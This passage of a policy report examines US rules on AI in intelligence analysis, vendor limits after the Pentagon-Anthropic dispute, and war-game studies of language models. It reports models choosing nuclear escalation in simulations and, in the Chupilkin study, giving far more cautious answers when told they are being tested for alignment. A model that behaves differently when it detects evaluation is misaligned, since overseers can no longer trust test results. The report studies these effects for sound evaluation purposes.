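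Other parts of ICD 505 do depend on NSM-25. The directive requires ODNI to create a risk management framework for the intelligence agencies that includes at least the restrictions in the 2024 framework. A lawyer could argue that this requirement now refers to nothing, or that the agencies adopted the restrictions as their own and must keep them until ODNI changes its policy. A lawyer could also argue that the whole directive is "associated guidance". ODNI could settle the matter with a one-page notice.

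Statutes are safer from this kind of change because a president cannot repeal them by memorandum. ICD 505 lists section 6702 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023 among its legal authorities, and the 2024 framework cited it for some duties of chief AI officers. Neither document cites the section as requiring a warning to readers.

### The replacement policies

NSPM-11 required a new set of documents. Those most relevant to analysis were due either 90 days later, on 3 September 2026, or 120 days later, on 3 October.

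| Due | Document or task | Possible bearing on analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | A policy for governing AI in national security systems | Could restore a duty to warn readers |
| 3 September | A classified annex | Unknown to outsiders |
| 3 September | An updated Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons | Little |
| 3 October | New procurement processes for models from several vendors | Could include rights to information about a model |
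| 3 October | A joint strategy on AI risk management and assurance | Baseline security practices |
| 3 October | Standard methods for testing and evaluating AI | Could reveal how often a tool errs |
| 3 October | An AI curriculum for staff | Could cover automation bias |

The governance policy is the natural replacement for the framework, but neither it nor the updated weapons directive seems to have been published. Whether agencies met the October deadlines is harder to tell, because White House officials review the testing methods and the joint strategy before publication, and agencies may classify some of the methods.

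The governance policy, once it appears, may not address whether readers should be told that AI was used. The White House wants the policy to resemble, where appropriate, the rules for systems outside national security. Those rules were not written for finished intelligence, so someone would have to add a requirement to warn readers.

### Speed and safeguards

The administration argues that its predecessors slowed adoption with unnecessary bureaucracy while rivals deployed AI with little regard for human oversight. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also says the agencies' demand for AI is surging. CIA Director John Ratcliffe has said that the agency will experiment and correct course as it goes. According to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026), the CIA has reorganised its digital directorate and opened an office to deal with companies, and the National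 Security Agency is creating an AI mission centre.

The British study supports part of this argument. British standards require assessments to be comprehensive, and Hughes and colleagues conclude that an agency could breach them by refusing to use AI that would find important patterns. Long approval procedures therefore carry a risk too. But that risk is a much better argument against slow testing than against a warning, which takes one sentence and causes no delay. NSPM-11 still requires agencies to test AI systems, but it does not require them to warn readers.

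In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz give separate assessments of the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and co-author of the experiment on trust in AI, sees more continuity than change because both presidents' memoranda keep commanders and agency heads responsible for how they use AI. But he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI.

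Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, sees the policy as a way for the government to rely safely on technology it did not build. Contracts require vendors to meet the government's standards, and the agencies develop their own ways to test whether vendors meet them. He wants Congress to write the policy's main elements into law.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, is more critical. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), it objects that NSPM-11 mentions civil liberties but gives agencies few instructions for protecting them, whereas the old framework set out concrete steps. It also objects to the memorandum's reference to the privacy of "American citizens", because the same protections cover many non-citizens.

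On warnings to readers, EPIC's reading fits the text best. NSPM-11 defines reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability, all of which describe how a system behaves. A system could meet all four definitions and a president could still read its summary without knowing a model wrote it. Horowitz is right that somebody remains accountable, but accountability usually takes effect after a mistake, and the reader needs the warning beforehand.

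Recent evidence from the Pentagon suggests that general principles are not enough. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects about the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which were set out in a 2021 memo and are not binding. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

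The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and the survey did not look specifically at intelligence analysis. Most of the teams had at least begun to follow the principles. Still, the results are a reason to expect uneven compliance if the duty to warn readers is kept only as good practice.

### Whether a vendor may set limits

If the government drops a safeguard, a company could try to keep it by contract. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested how far a vendor can do this. According to Nguyen, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", without the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute ended with the Pentagon designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

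NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system they depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without their knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also terminate contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Exceptions can last no more than a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says these policies will probably become contract requirements.

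The text clearly bars a vendor from switching off a model during a war. It is less clear about a vendor that asks for a limit before signing and promises to go to court, rather than cut off service, if the government breaks it. A model's own refusals are a harder case. If a company trained its model to decline to write an assessment for ministers unless it could label the assessment as AI-written, an agency could call that a way of preventing use, even though the old framework required much the same warning.

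The government can reasonably argue that elected leaders and their officials should decide how to use lawful tools, and that forces in combat cannot depend on a vendor's consent. A vendor can reply that it may know better than its customer where the model fails, and that a customer who dislikes its terms can buy elsewhere. Buying elsewhere has become easy. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies for AI on its classified networks. Horowitz nevertheless asks what the country gains by losing access to one of the leading developers.

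*Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic was asking the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the designation. A ruling on the designation might not settle who may set limits on use. Nguyen thinks Congress should set them, and the case for this is strong because contract terms differ between vendors and either side can seek to renegotiate them.

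The part of NSPM-11 on model changes could help inspectors. If vendors need approval for material changes, agencies should know when version 4.2 of a model becomes 4.3. Agencies could then repeat their tests before analysts rely on the new version, although the memorandum does not require vendors to keep the old one available.

### Whether a warning changes how people read

The British study does not show that labelling the intelligence as AI-generated made officials sceptical, because all 16 knew it came from AI and no comparison group read the same report without being told. They may have been reacting to the opaque system or the high stakes. The study also cannot show whether their scepticism improved their decisions, because the threat was invented and the researchers did not score anyone's answers against an outcome.

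Making readers more sceptical is useful only if they were too trusting before. Suppose 80 of 100 AI-assisted judgements are right, and a reader gives each a 70 per cent chance of being right. The reader's average Brier score, for which lower is better, is 0.17. If a general label saying that AI was used makes the reader cut every estimate to 55 per cent, the score worsens to 0.22. But if only 40 of the judgements are right, the same cut improves the score from 0.33 to 0.26.

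A warning is more useful if it helps the reader tell good judgements from bad ones. Suppose 80 of 100 judgements are right, and a specific caveat leads the reader to put the chance of being right at 75 per cent for those 80 and 40 per cent for the 20 wrong ones. The score then falls to 0.08. An agency could test whether real caveats have any such effect by giving officials from other departments old assessments whose outcomes it knows. Each official would see one of three versions, with no label, a general label or a specific caveat. The agency should also test different formats, because readers may soon become as used to a watermark on every page as they are to the classification marking.

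For the assessment of Norland, a specific caveat might read:

> The forecast of an exercise relies on a model's summary of six reports. An analyst has read two of them.

A minister needs no knowledge of AI to understand that, and can ask someone to read the other four.

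## Language models in simulated international crises

A caveat on an AI-assisted assessment is more useful if the agency knows how the model tends to judge questions of war. Since 2024 researchers have studied this by putting language models into simulated crises as national leaders or their advisers. The results, which have led to alarming headlines, are weaker evidence about models that assist analysts than about models that give orders.

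### How a simulated crisis works

Researchers write a scenario, such as a border dispute between two nuclear powers. They tell each model which country it leads or advises, what is at stake and what forces the country has. The model then picks an action from a menu that might run from a diplomatic protest to a nuclear strike. In a game with several turns, ordinary software or another model works out the consequences before the next turn. Because a model's answers vary, researchers repeat the game or question.

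Researchers compare games by giving each action an escalation score. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a ladder of 30 actions, which the models saw only as descriptions in words. Large military exercises scored 40, moving tactical nuclear weapons forward 175, a limited nuclear strike 450 and an all-out nuclear attack 1,000. The choice of numbers affects the results. A model that holds exercises for three turns and then launches a limited nuclear strike averages 142.5, which is lower than the 175 averaged by a model that moves tactical nuclear weapons forward on all four turns but never fires one. The highest action in a game therefore matters as well as the average.

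The best-known early study is Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for invented nations. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident, and a separate model described the consequences of each day's actions, according to a brief from Stanford HAI, a university AI institute. All five models escalated, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 later models.

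*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a two-move game about a conflict between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or just to give the team's actions. Agencies would no longer use any of these models, but newer ones are also sensitive to instructions.

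### Payne's nuclear games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. To simulate accidents, the software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one.

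Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because he appears to count any action scoring 450 or more, including two, at 850 and 950, that are final threats rather than strikes. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because the accident rule escalated a lesser action by GPT-5.2. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions on the ladder, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender.

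Deadlines seemed to make a large difference to GPT-5.2, which reached 450 or more in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. The models read in one scenario that whoever struck first "will likely survive and dominate", and in another that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation.

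The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. Threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after either side had crossed the nuclear threshold. A concession could only lose territory, so a human player who wanted to win would have had little reason to make one either.

But the rules cannot fully explain the models' behaviour, because models playing under the same rules behaved differently. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a scenario about alliances, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own game between two AI-controlled nuclear powers and argue that the cause of such escalation is still unknown. Matlin (2026),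 in *Position*, identifies a model acting as referee as one possible cause, because it can push a game towards escalation. Payne's referee was ordinary software, so this could not have happened in his games. Researchers could narrow down the causes by replaying the games with one change at a time, such as giving points for a negotiated settlement.

### Models as advisers

In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, a general test of models' diplomatic preferences. Its researchers have since worked with the company Scale AI on a larger test of nuclear policy, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts. The researchers varied which country the model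 was advising and added sentences such as a warning that the state's survival was in danger, producing 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses in all.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. Half the scenarios concerned escalation and offered five options: avoid escalation, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten to use nuclear weapons, or use them. The two nuclear options made up between 8 per cent (ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM) of a model's answers. Most of these were threats, and no model recommended using a nuclear weapon in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers. Picking at random would have produced a nuclear option 40 per cent of the time.

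Gemini recommended no escalation in 58 per cent of its answers, more often than any other model, but it was also the most likely to recommend using a nuclear weapon. An agency that chose its model by how often it recommended no escalation would have picked Gemini.

Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences between countries may be strategically appropriate, and their test cannot show whether they are. The finding is still a warning for analysts, because a model that associates North Korea with nuclear use might also interpret an ambiguous report about a North Korean exercise as a sign of it.

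The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, although the researchers changed only the order of the options between runs. Full agreement is a strict test, since even a model that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time would achieve it on only 44 per cent of prompts (0.85⁵). But such a model would also give the same answer in at least four of the five runs on 84 per cent of prompts, and the actual figure was 67 per cent. The models must therefore have been much less consistent on some prompts. An analyst who asks only once cannot tell whether the model would give the same answer again.

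In Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models acting as advisers recommended nuclear strikes far more often. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of what the prompt called an academic game. Touchent used this framing because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. The opponent could not retaliate, the country's leaders expected to win, and the prompt did not mention civilians. The models faced three versions of the crisis in four languages, with 30 runs of each combination.

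GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these experiments, with very different results.

| Experiment | Role of GPT-5.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leader of an invented state | Scored 450 or more in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Leader of an invented state | Scored 450 or more in every game |
| Touchent | Adviser in a game against a defenceless opponent | Launched a nuclear strike in 93–100% of runs, depending on the scenario and language |
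| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a real state | Recommended nuclear use in at most 1.9% of answers |

Whether GPT-5.2 appears reckless or restrained depends mostly on the experiment. The figures are not strictly comparable, though, because a model has many chances to escalate in a long game but only one when answering a single question.

Touchent's main finding is that some models' launch rates differed by language. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese runs. When neither side was ahead, the figures were 93 and 17 per cent. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. Each percentage is approximate because there were only 30 runs per combination. Sarah Logan worried that English text would dominate what models learn, and Touchent's results suggest that language can also affect what some of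 them recommend.

Touchent also found that telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write out all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent in the scenario where it was already winning. When the prompt was still in English but told the model to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. An agency that added a similar instruction to get a fuller audit log could change the model's advice without expecting to.

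### What happens when a model is told about the test

Chupilkin's *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) includes the newest models in any of these experiments. It covers 20 models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3. Each model played a leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war to force another government to change its policy. The prompt gave forecasts of the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost, each either high or low, for a total of 32 combinations. The models rated their willingness to start the war from 0 to 100, ten times for each combination.

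Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added to the start of the prompt. The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models. The drop ranged from 5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose average fell almost to zero.

The sentence also changed which forecast had the largest effect on the rating. Without it, this was the probability of success for 17 of the 20 models, while with it, this was civilian victims for 12. The change came mainly from the models giving less weight to success and domestic support. Any increase in the relative weight of civilian victims was small enough to be due to chance. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and the experiment could not have shown that they were.

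These results matter for any agency that plans to test a model before using it, because a model that recognises a test may look more cautious than it will be in use. The agency could check for this by putting the same questions to the model in an openly labelled test and in analysts' ordinary work, then comparing the answers. The baseline results also give analysts a reason to take care when estimating the chance of success in a war. If a model helps to advise on that war, an error in this estimate would probably affect its advice more than an error in any other forecast.

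### How close this comes to analysis

Chupilkin's prompt gave the model forecasts attributed to analysts and asked it to decide what to do about them, whereas an intelligence agency would mostly use a model to help produce forecasts. None of these experiments gave a model ambiguous warning reports, asked for the chance of an attack and scored the answer against what happened. Forecasting tournaments and tests on fictional dossiers cover parts of that task, but not under crisis conditions.

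The forecasts in Payne's games come closest. Claude's predictions of its opponent's next action were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. By Payne's count, 66, 59 and 51 per cent of their predictions, respectively, were within 50 points. A 50-point margin is lenient at the lower end of the escalation ladder, where only 40 points separate artillery exchanges from all-out conventional war.

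Rare large errors matter more to a warning service than the average error. Claude underestimated its opponent by at least 200 points in 6 per cent of its forecasts, Gemini in 8 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 11 per cent. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but still forecast only a nuclear threat just before the attack that destroyed it. In another, Claude treated GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a threat as a sign of weakening resolve and lost when GPT-5.2 escalated. Israeli military intelligence made a similar mistake in 2023 when it took Hamas's restraint as evidence that Israel had deterred the group.

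The comparison is limited because Payne's models were predicting other models and had an accurate record of what the opponent had recently said and done. Analysts have to judge people, usually from much less reliable evidence.

A better experiment would use real crises, some that ended in an attack and some that ended peacefully. Researchers would change the names and details so that a model could not recall the outcome. They would give one model the same reports in three roles, as a leader, an adviser and an analyst, and ask each time for the probability of an attack within 30 days. If the estimates differed, the role would be distorting the analysis. If they did not, the existing experiments in which models play leaders would be more relevant to intelligence agencies than they now appear.

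### The human comparison

No people played the scenarios in Payne's study, although the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons earlier and more often than people in the same scenarios. The software introduced a random accident in 86 per cent of the games, but Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, wrote that unintended escalation in that share of games meant the models had exceeded what their own reasoning supported. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* pointed out that the study had not been peer-reviewed.

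People escalate in war games too. In Proud Prophet, an American exercise in 1983, a limited nuclear exchange grew into a general one, according to the political scientist Paul Bracken. But Reid Pauly, who studied records of American games from the Cold War, found in 2018 that senior players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Neither people nor models face real consequences in a game, but people can imagine those consequences and may worry about what colleagues will think.

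People and models can be compared fairly only if they play the same game. Lamparth and colleagues did this with experts, but the models they tested are now several generations old. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) describes four simulations in which six models and a group of business students received the same briefings and menus of actions. The method is right, but business students are a poor substitute for officials. Agencies would learn more from comparing officials working alone with officials working with a model, since nobody proposes to let the model decide.

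### What the results justify

These experiments give agencies good reason to distrust advice on the use of force from a model they have not tested, whether or not models are more aggressive than people. Changes that should hardly matter, such as the language of the reasoning or a single extra sentence, sometimes reversed a recommendation or reordered the reasons for it.

The results also support testing before use. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each question, shuffling the order of the options and changing the countries involved, all of which software can do with little effort. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 prompts based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and American military ethics rules, and found serious gaps among them. Such a test can show that a model does not know the rules, but not whether it can judge an adversary's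 intentions.

Testing cannot rule out rare failures. If a model never recommends a nuclear strike in 1,000 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, and it might be higher still if real crises differ from the test. Matlin therefore argues that war games using language models should not inform planning, policy or crisis response without a safety case, which is a documented argument, open to audit by others, that the system is safe for that purpose. On this view, good performance in a war game does not show that a model is safe, although the game can reveal faults.

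The experiments do not by themselves justify keeping models out of intelligence analysis, because they hardly tested models on that work. A model that recommends a strike in a board game may still translate an intercept accurately. The case is stronger for barring an agency from passing on a model's recommendation to use force unless a person has independently reached the same view, since the model might have recommended something different on another run. Whether to forbid more than that depends largely on who should be accountable for a war, and simulations cannot answer that question.

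## Proposals to limit AI in decisions to go to war

Sarah Logan's procurement rules and Yee-Kuang Heng's challenge function both come from a project mainly about the decision to start a war. In August 2025 Erskine collected the project's recommendations in a policy report for the Australian government. Some contributors want to restrict AI in that decision, while others think AI could make war less likely.

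### The Australian project

Australia's Department of Defence funded the two-and-a-half-year project. Erskine and Steven Miller of Harvard brought together researchers in fields from law to mathematics for workshops in Canberra in June 2023 and July 2024. Nine senior officials from Defence and three other departments discussed the draft recommendations with them at a one-day roundtable, but the researchers alone are responsible for the final text.

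The report consists of 19 short briefs by different authors, so it does not represent an agreed position. Most argue from theory, law or history, but Paul Lushenko, an American army officer, surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. He found that officers trusted AI more if people oversaw it and if international rules governed it. This fits Ben Green's warning that oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable.

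Erskine groups the risks under four headings, which she calls complications.

- AI may displace human judgement. Deterrence assumes that the people on the other side feel fear and can recognise a signal to back down, and software may do neither.
- Automation bias may affect the leaders who decide on war as well as analysts.
- A government that relied on an opaque system may be unable to explain to its citizens, or to other states, why it went to war.
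- AI may change how the state itself works, for example by cutting people out of the chain of command.

In *Computer says, “war”?* (2026), Erskine and Miller distinguish two ways AI could contribute to a war. An automated defence system could open fire by itself, or a decision-support system could inform leaders who then decide. Intelligence analysis falls mainly under the second. The Australian National University has given the UN's disarmament office an abridged version of the recommendations.

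### Four limits, from strict to mild

Jenny Davis proposes the strictest limit, a ban on automating the decision to use force. She also wants people with deep knowledge of the subject, such as senior officers and intelligence specialists, to be "core decision makers" when AI is involved. An engineer may know how a model makes its forecasts but not that a particular country's army moves to the coast every May. Davis would teach these experts the basics of AI and keep assessing their knowledge of their own fields.

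In a democracy, elected leaders are supposed to decide whether to go to war, so the proposal makes most sense if it gives experts a right to question the evidence before leaders decide. But an expert who has four minutes and a single recommendation can do little except approve it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) shows that human oversight often fails for reasons outside the overseer's control, and argues that the law should avoid making the overseer a scapegoat.

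Benjamin Zala of Monash University proposes limiting what governments may do with AI-assisted warning data. He would prioritize uses such as working out how to evade an incoming attack or checking compliance with arms control agreements. He does not list forbidden uses, but his reasoning counts against launching a missile strike based on such data, because a strike cannot be undone, whereas a submarine that changes course after a false alarm loses little.

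Zala also wants risk assessments to cover early warning by allies without nuclear weapons. This matters to Australia, which hosts Pine Gap, a joint base that relays data from American early-warning satellites. Zala would also include conventional weapons that can threaten nuclear forces, such as precision missiles.

Ashley Deeks sets a milder condition, since a machine could meet it. She advises governments to hesitate before replacing people with a system that is no more accurate, because adversaries may forgive a person's mistake more readily than a machine's. One possible reason, according to Just Security's *The Path to War Is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, is that a state may retaliate mainly to punish its rival for letting a machine make lethal decisions.

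If Deeks is right about forgiveness, a small advantage in accuracy is not enough. Suppose that a mistaken attack leads to retaliation 20 per cent of the time if a person was to blame and 50 per cent of the time if a machine was. If people make mistakes at a rate *e*ₕ and the machine at a rate *e*ₘ, the machine is less likely to start a war only if

0.5 × *e*ₘ < 0.2 × *e*ₕ.

The machine would have to make less than 40 per cent as many mistakes as people do. These figures are invented, and real ones would be very hard to estimate.

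A government would also have to define accuracy by measuring missed attacks and false alarms separately. If one in 10,000 ambiguous radar tracks is a real attack, software that always reports "no attack" is right 99.99 per cent of the time but misses every real attack. There have been few real attacks to test a system on, so most of the evidence would come from simulations.

Erskine's proposal is the mildest. States already accept legal and moral limits on going to war, and she wants to add "supplementary responsibilities of restraint" on whether, when and how leaders consult AI about it. Her brief does not specify these responsibilities, but it does recommend teaching leaders that a model's outputs are "data-driven guesses". She also wants governments to state explicitly that political and military leaders, along with the legislature, remain responsible. Designers, she argues, should avoid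 making the software seem human and should build in reminders of its limits.

These measures would cost little and cause no delay, and a government could adopt them without waiting for a treaty. However, an inspector could confirm that a minister saw the reminder but could not tell whether it affected the minister's decision.

### False certainty and lost time

Erskine bases her case on two risks. The first, which she calls misplaced responsibility, is that leaders may imagine the software can bear responsibility for a decision. The second, which she calls predicted permissibility, is that they may treat its output as a single, certain answer to a complex, uncertain question.

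Suppose a system estimates an 84 per cent chance that Norland will attack within ten days. International law also requires that force be necessary and the planned response proportionate, and a forecast of Norland's behaviour cannot establish either. But ministers who see that figure on the first page may feel they have already dealt with the hardest part.

Governments have made both errors without AI. The 2002 estimate on Iraq expressed far too much certainty, and leaders could point to the agencies' judgement when they defended the war. Erskine does not show how much worse AI would make these errors. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of officials the same assessment, attributed to an analyst for one group and to a model for the other, and comparing how many alternatives each group discussed.

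Neil Renic, who studies the ethics of war, examines the principle that a state should not go to war without a reasonable prospect of success. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (2026), he doubts that AI would judge this prospect much better than people do, because morale, will and luck are so hard to quantify. He admits that people have a dismal record. Many Western and Russian experts, for example, expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly in 2022.

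Renic also argues that someone must define success. For Ukraine it could mean recovering Crimea, regaining the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. A model could estimate the chance of each, but the estimates would not show which was worth fighting for. In Libya in 2011, he writes, software would surely have predicted a swift military victory for NATO. That prediction would have been correct, but it would have left out the country's political disintegration.

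This is a good argument against asking a model only whether a war can be won, but it is less persuasive against consulting one at all, since a government could also ask what might happen after Gaddafi fell. In Renic's other main example, the American reliance on body counts in Vietnam, officials misused statistics without AI.

Renic's point about speed is easier to test. He thinks fast, falsely confident advice makes people less sensitive to the tragedy of war and less able to use judgement. He wants governments to keep some "slack" in the process, even if that is inefficient, so that people can improvise when circumstances change. He also suggests virtual reality exercises to find the point at which people can no longer reason morally or overrule the system. An agency could give officials the same flawed recommendation with 60, 20 or five minutes to consider it and count how many object.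 If hardly anybody objects at five minutes, a rule requiring human approval offers little protection at that speed.

### Who answers for a mistaken attack

The UN Charter generally forbids states to use force against each other but allows self-defence against an armed attack. Some governments interpret self-defence as also covering an imminent attack. Deeks asks what follows if an AI system wrongly reports an imminent attack and the state strikes first.

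She concludes that the state has probably broken international law unless its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable, or it has another recognised excuse. There is little precedent. In 1988 the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States suggested that such an error might not make it legally responsible. Under a stricter reading of the Charter, a state would be responsible whenever there had been no attack, however careful it had been.

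Deeks describes three cases involving armed underwater drones. In the first, badly trained drones mistake passing warships for attackers and sink them. In the second, a hostile state has poisoned the training data. In the third, one country's drones use sonar to examine another country's drones, which respond by jamming it. The first country's drones classify the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots, and the second country's drones sink them with missiles. The two sides end up fighting even though every step was defensive and no person decided to start a fight.

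Whether such mistakes are reasonable depends largely on what the state did beforehand. Deeks wants governments to secure their systems against tampering and suggests testing allies' systems against one another. She also wants Australia and its close allies to say publicly what standard of care they think the law requires.

This standard makes records valuable to an intelligence agency. A government that attacked Norland because of a false report would have to show what material the model had been given, who had checked its output and how it had performed in tests. Sarah Logan has since addressed what to do if such records do not exist. According to Erskine and Miller, she would use rules of evidence from international criminal law to apportion accountability.

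The law on self-defence is a weak control on its own, because its test is whether there was an attack and it has no specific rule on how a government should decide that. Any legal judgement also comes after the government has carried out its strike.

### The case for AI in a crisis

Nicholas Wheeler of the University of Birmingham and Marcus Holmes of William & Mary think AI could help leaders recognise an adversary's fear. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, whose response then seems to confirm the first state's suspicions. Leaders show what the two scholars call security dilemma sensibility when they consider that the other side may be frightened and that their own actions may be the cause.

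For example, a leader could ask a model to describe the past month as Norland's generals would have seen it. The description might include the arrival of the leader's own destroyers off Port Asker three days before the ammunition trains started running. An analyst could notice this too, but might not have time to look for it while tracking the trains.

Wheeler and Holmes support their case with thought experiments about the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983 that alarmed some Soviet officials. They have not shown that a real model would have helped. A model that is good at suggesting fear as a motive could also suggest it when a government is planning an attack, so leaders should ask for the evidence for both explanations. Wheeler and Holmes worry that relying on AI could make diplomacy less personal, and want leaders to keep talking to each other directly.

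The best-known false alarm of that period supports keeping a person involved. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz) retells how a Soviet warning system reported, with its highest level of confidence, five American missiles in September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and did not report it, although protocol required him to. He was right, but one case does not show how often people in his position would be right.

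Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues that software can help leaders without acting for them. It can support memory and attention, narrow down and rank options, and compensate for fatigue, which would probably help a cabinet on its third night without sleep. But narrowing the options also influences the decision. If the software leaves out a private call to Norland's president, ministers may never discuss making one. Vold wants regulators to monitor such tools continually, partly because people who depend on a tool may think less well if it changes or stops working.

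Osonde Osoba objects that heavy safeguards could delay a response to an attack. Suppose Norland could seize a disputed island in six hours and the defenders need four hours to get there. If their ministers decide in one hour, the defenders arrive after five hours, before Norland has finished. If checks on AI add two hours, they arrive after seven, which is too late, and Norland may think the attack worth trying. Osoba still wants rules for AI, because he believes even a minimal programme could encourage accountability, so his argument is for designing the checks efficiently. His objection applies less to nuclear retaliation, since a state whose submarines would survive a first strike does not have to respond within minutes.

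Others put the point more strongly. Turillazzi argues in *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces* that Australia's task is to make sure AI holds up under crisis pressure, not to slow its adoption. Filler (2026) writes in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that a commander who rejects a more precise AI-enabled option accepts avoidable harm "for the sake of moral safety". That is true only if the system is more precise, which Deeks's condition requires someone to establish first.

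In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) also saw an opportunity in software that can predict outcomes and compare the risks of different choices. Horowitz (2026) raises the possibility that leaders will become more cautious about where they use algorithms because they know the risks.

These arguments are good reasons to give leaders more to consider, such as another interpretation of the adversary's behaviour, but much weaker reasons to let a model recommend war, especially since models in simulated crises changed their advice when the prompt changed slightly.

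### One summary on its way to a strike

All four limits are easier to state than to apply, because a model can influence a decision long before anybody is thinking about war. Suppose a model reads 40 reports on Norland's army and writes that two brigades have moved to the border since 1 May. Six of the reports say one brigade has started returning to its barracks, but the model leaves this out.

An analyst relies on the summary and writes in an estimate that Norland will likely attack within ten days. An official shortens the estimate for a briefing and writes that the agencies expect an attack. After a two-hour meeting, the cabinet orders an air strike on the brigades' fuel depots. The ministers have not used AI themselves and may not know that anyone else did.

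| Proposed limit | Where it would help | Where it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Davis's ban on automation | If software had ordered the strike | This case, because the cabinet decided |
| Davis's experts as decision makers | A general might ask why one brigade's vehicles have gone | If the experts have read only the estimate |
| Zala's limit on warning data | The cabinet could move its aircraft to safety but not strike | If the estimate no longer shows that AI contributed |
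| Deeks's accuracy condition | The agency would have compared the model's summaries with analysts' before adopting it | If the agency says that the model only assists analysts, or if a good average hides rare but serious omissions |
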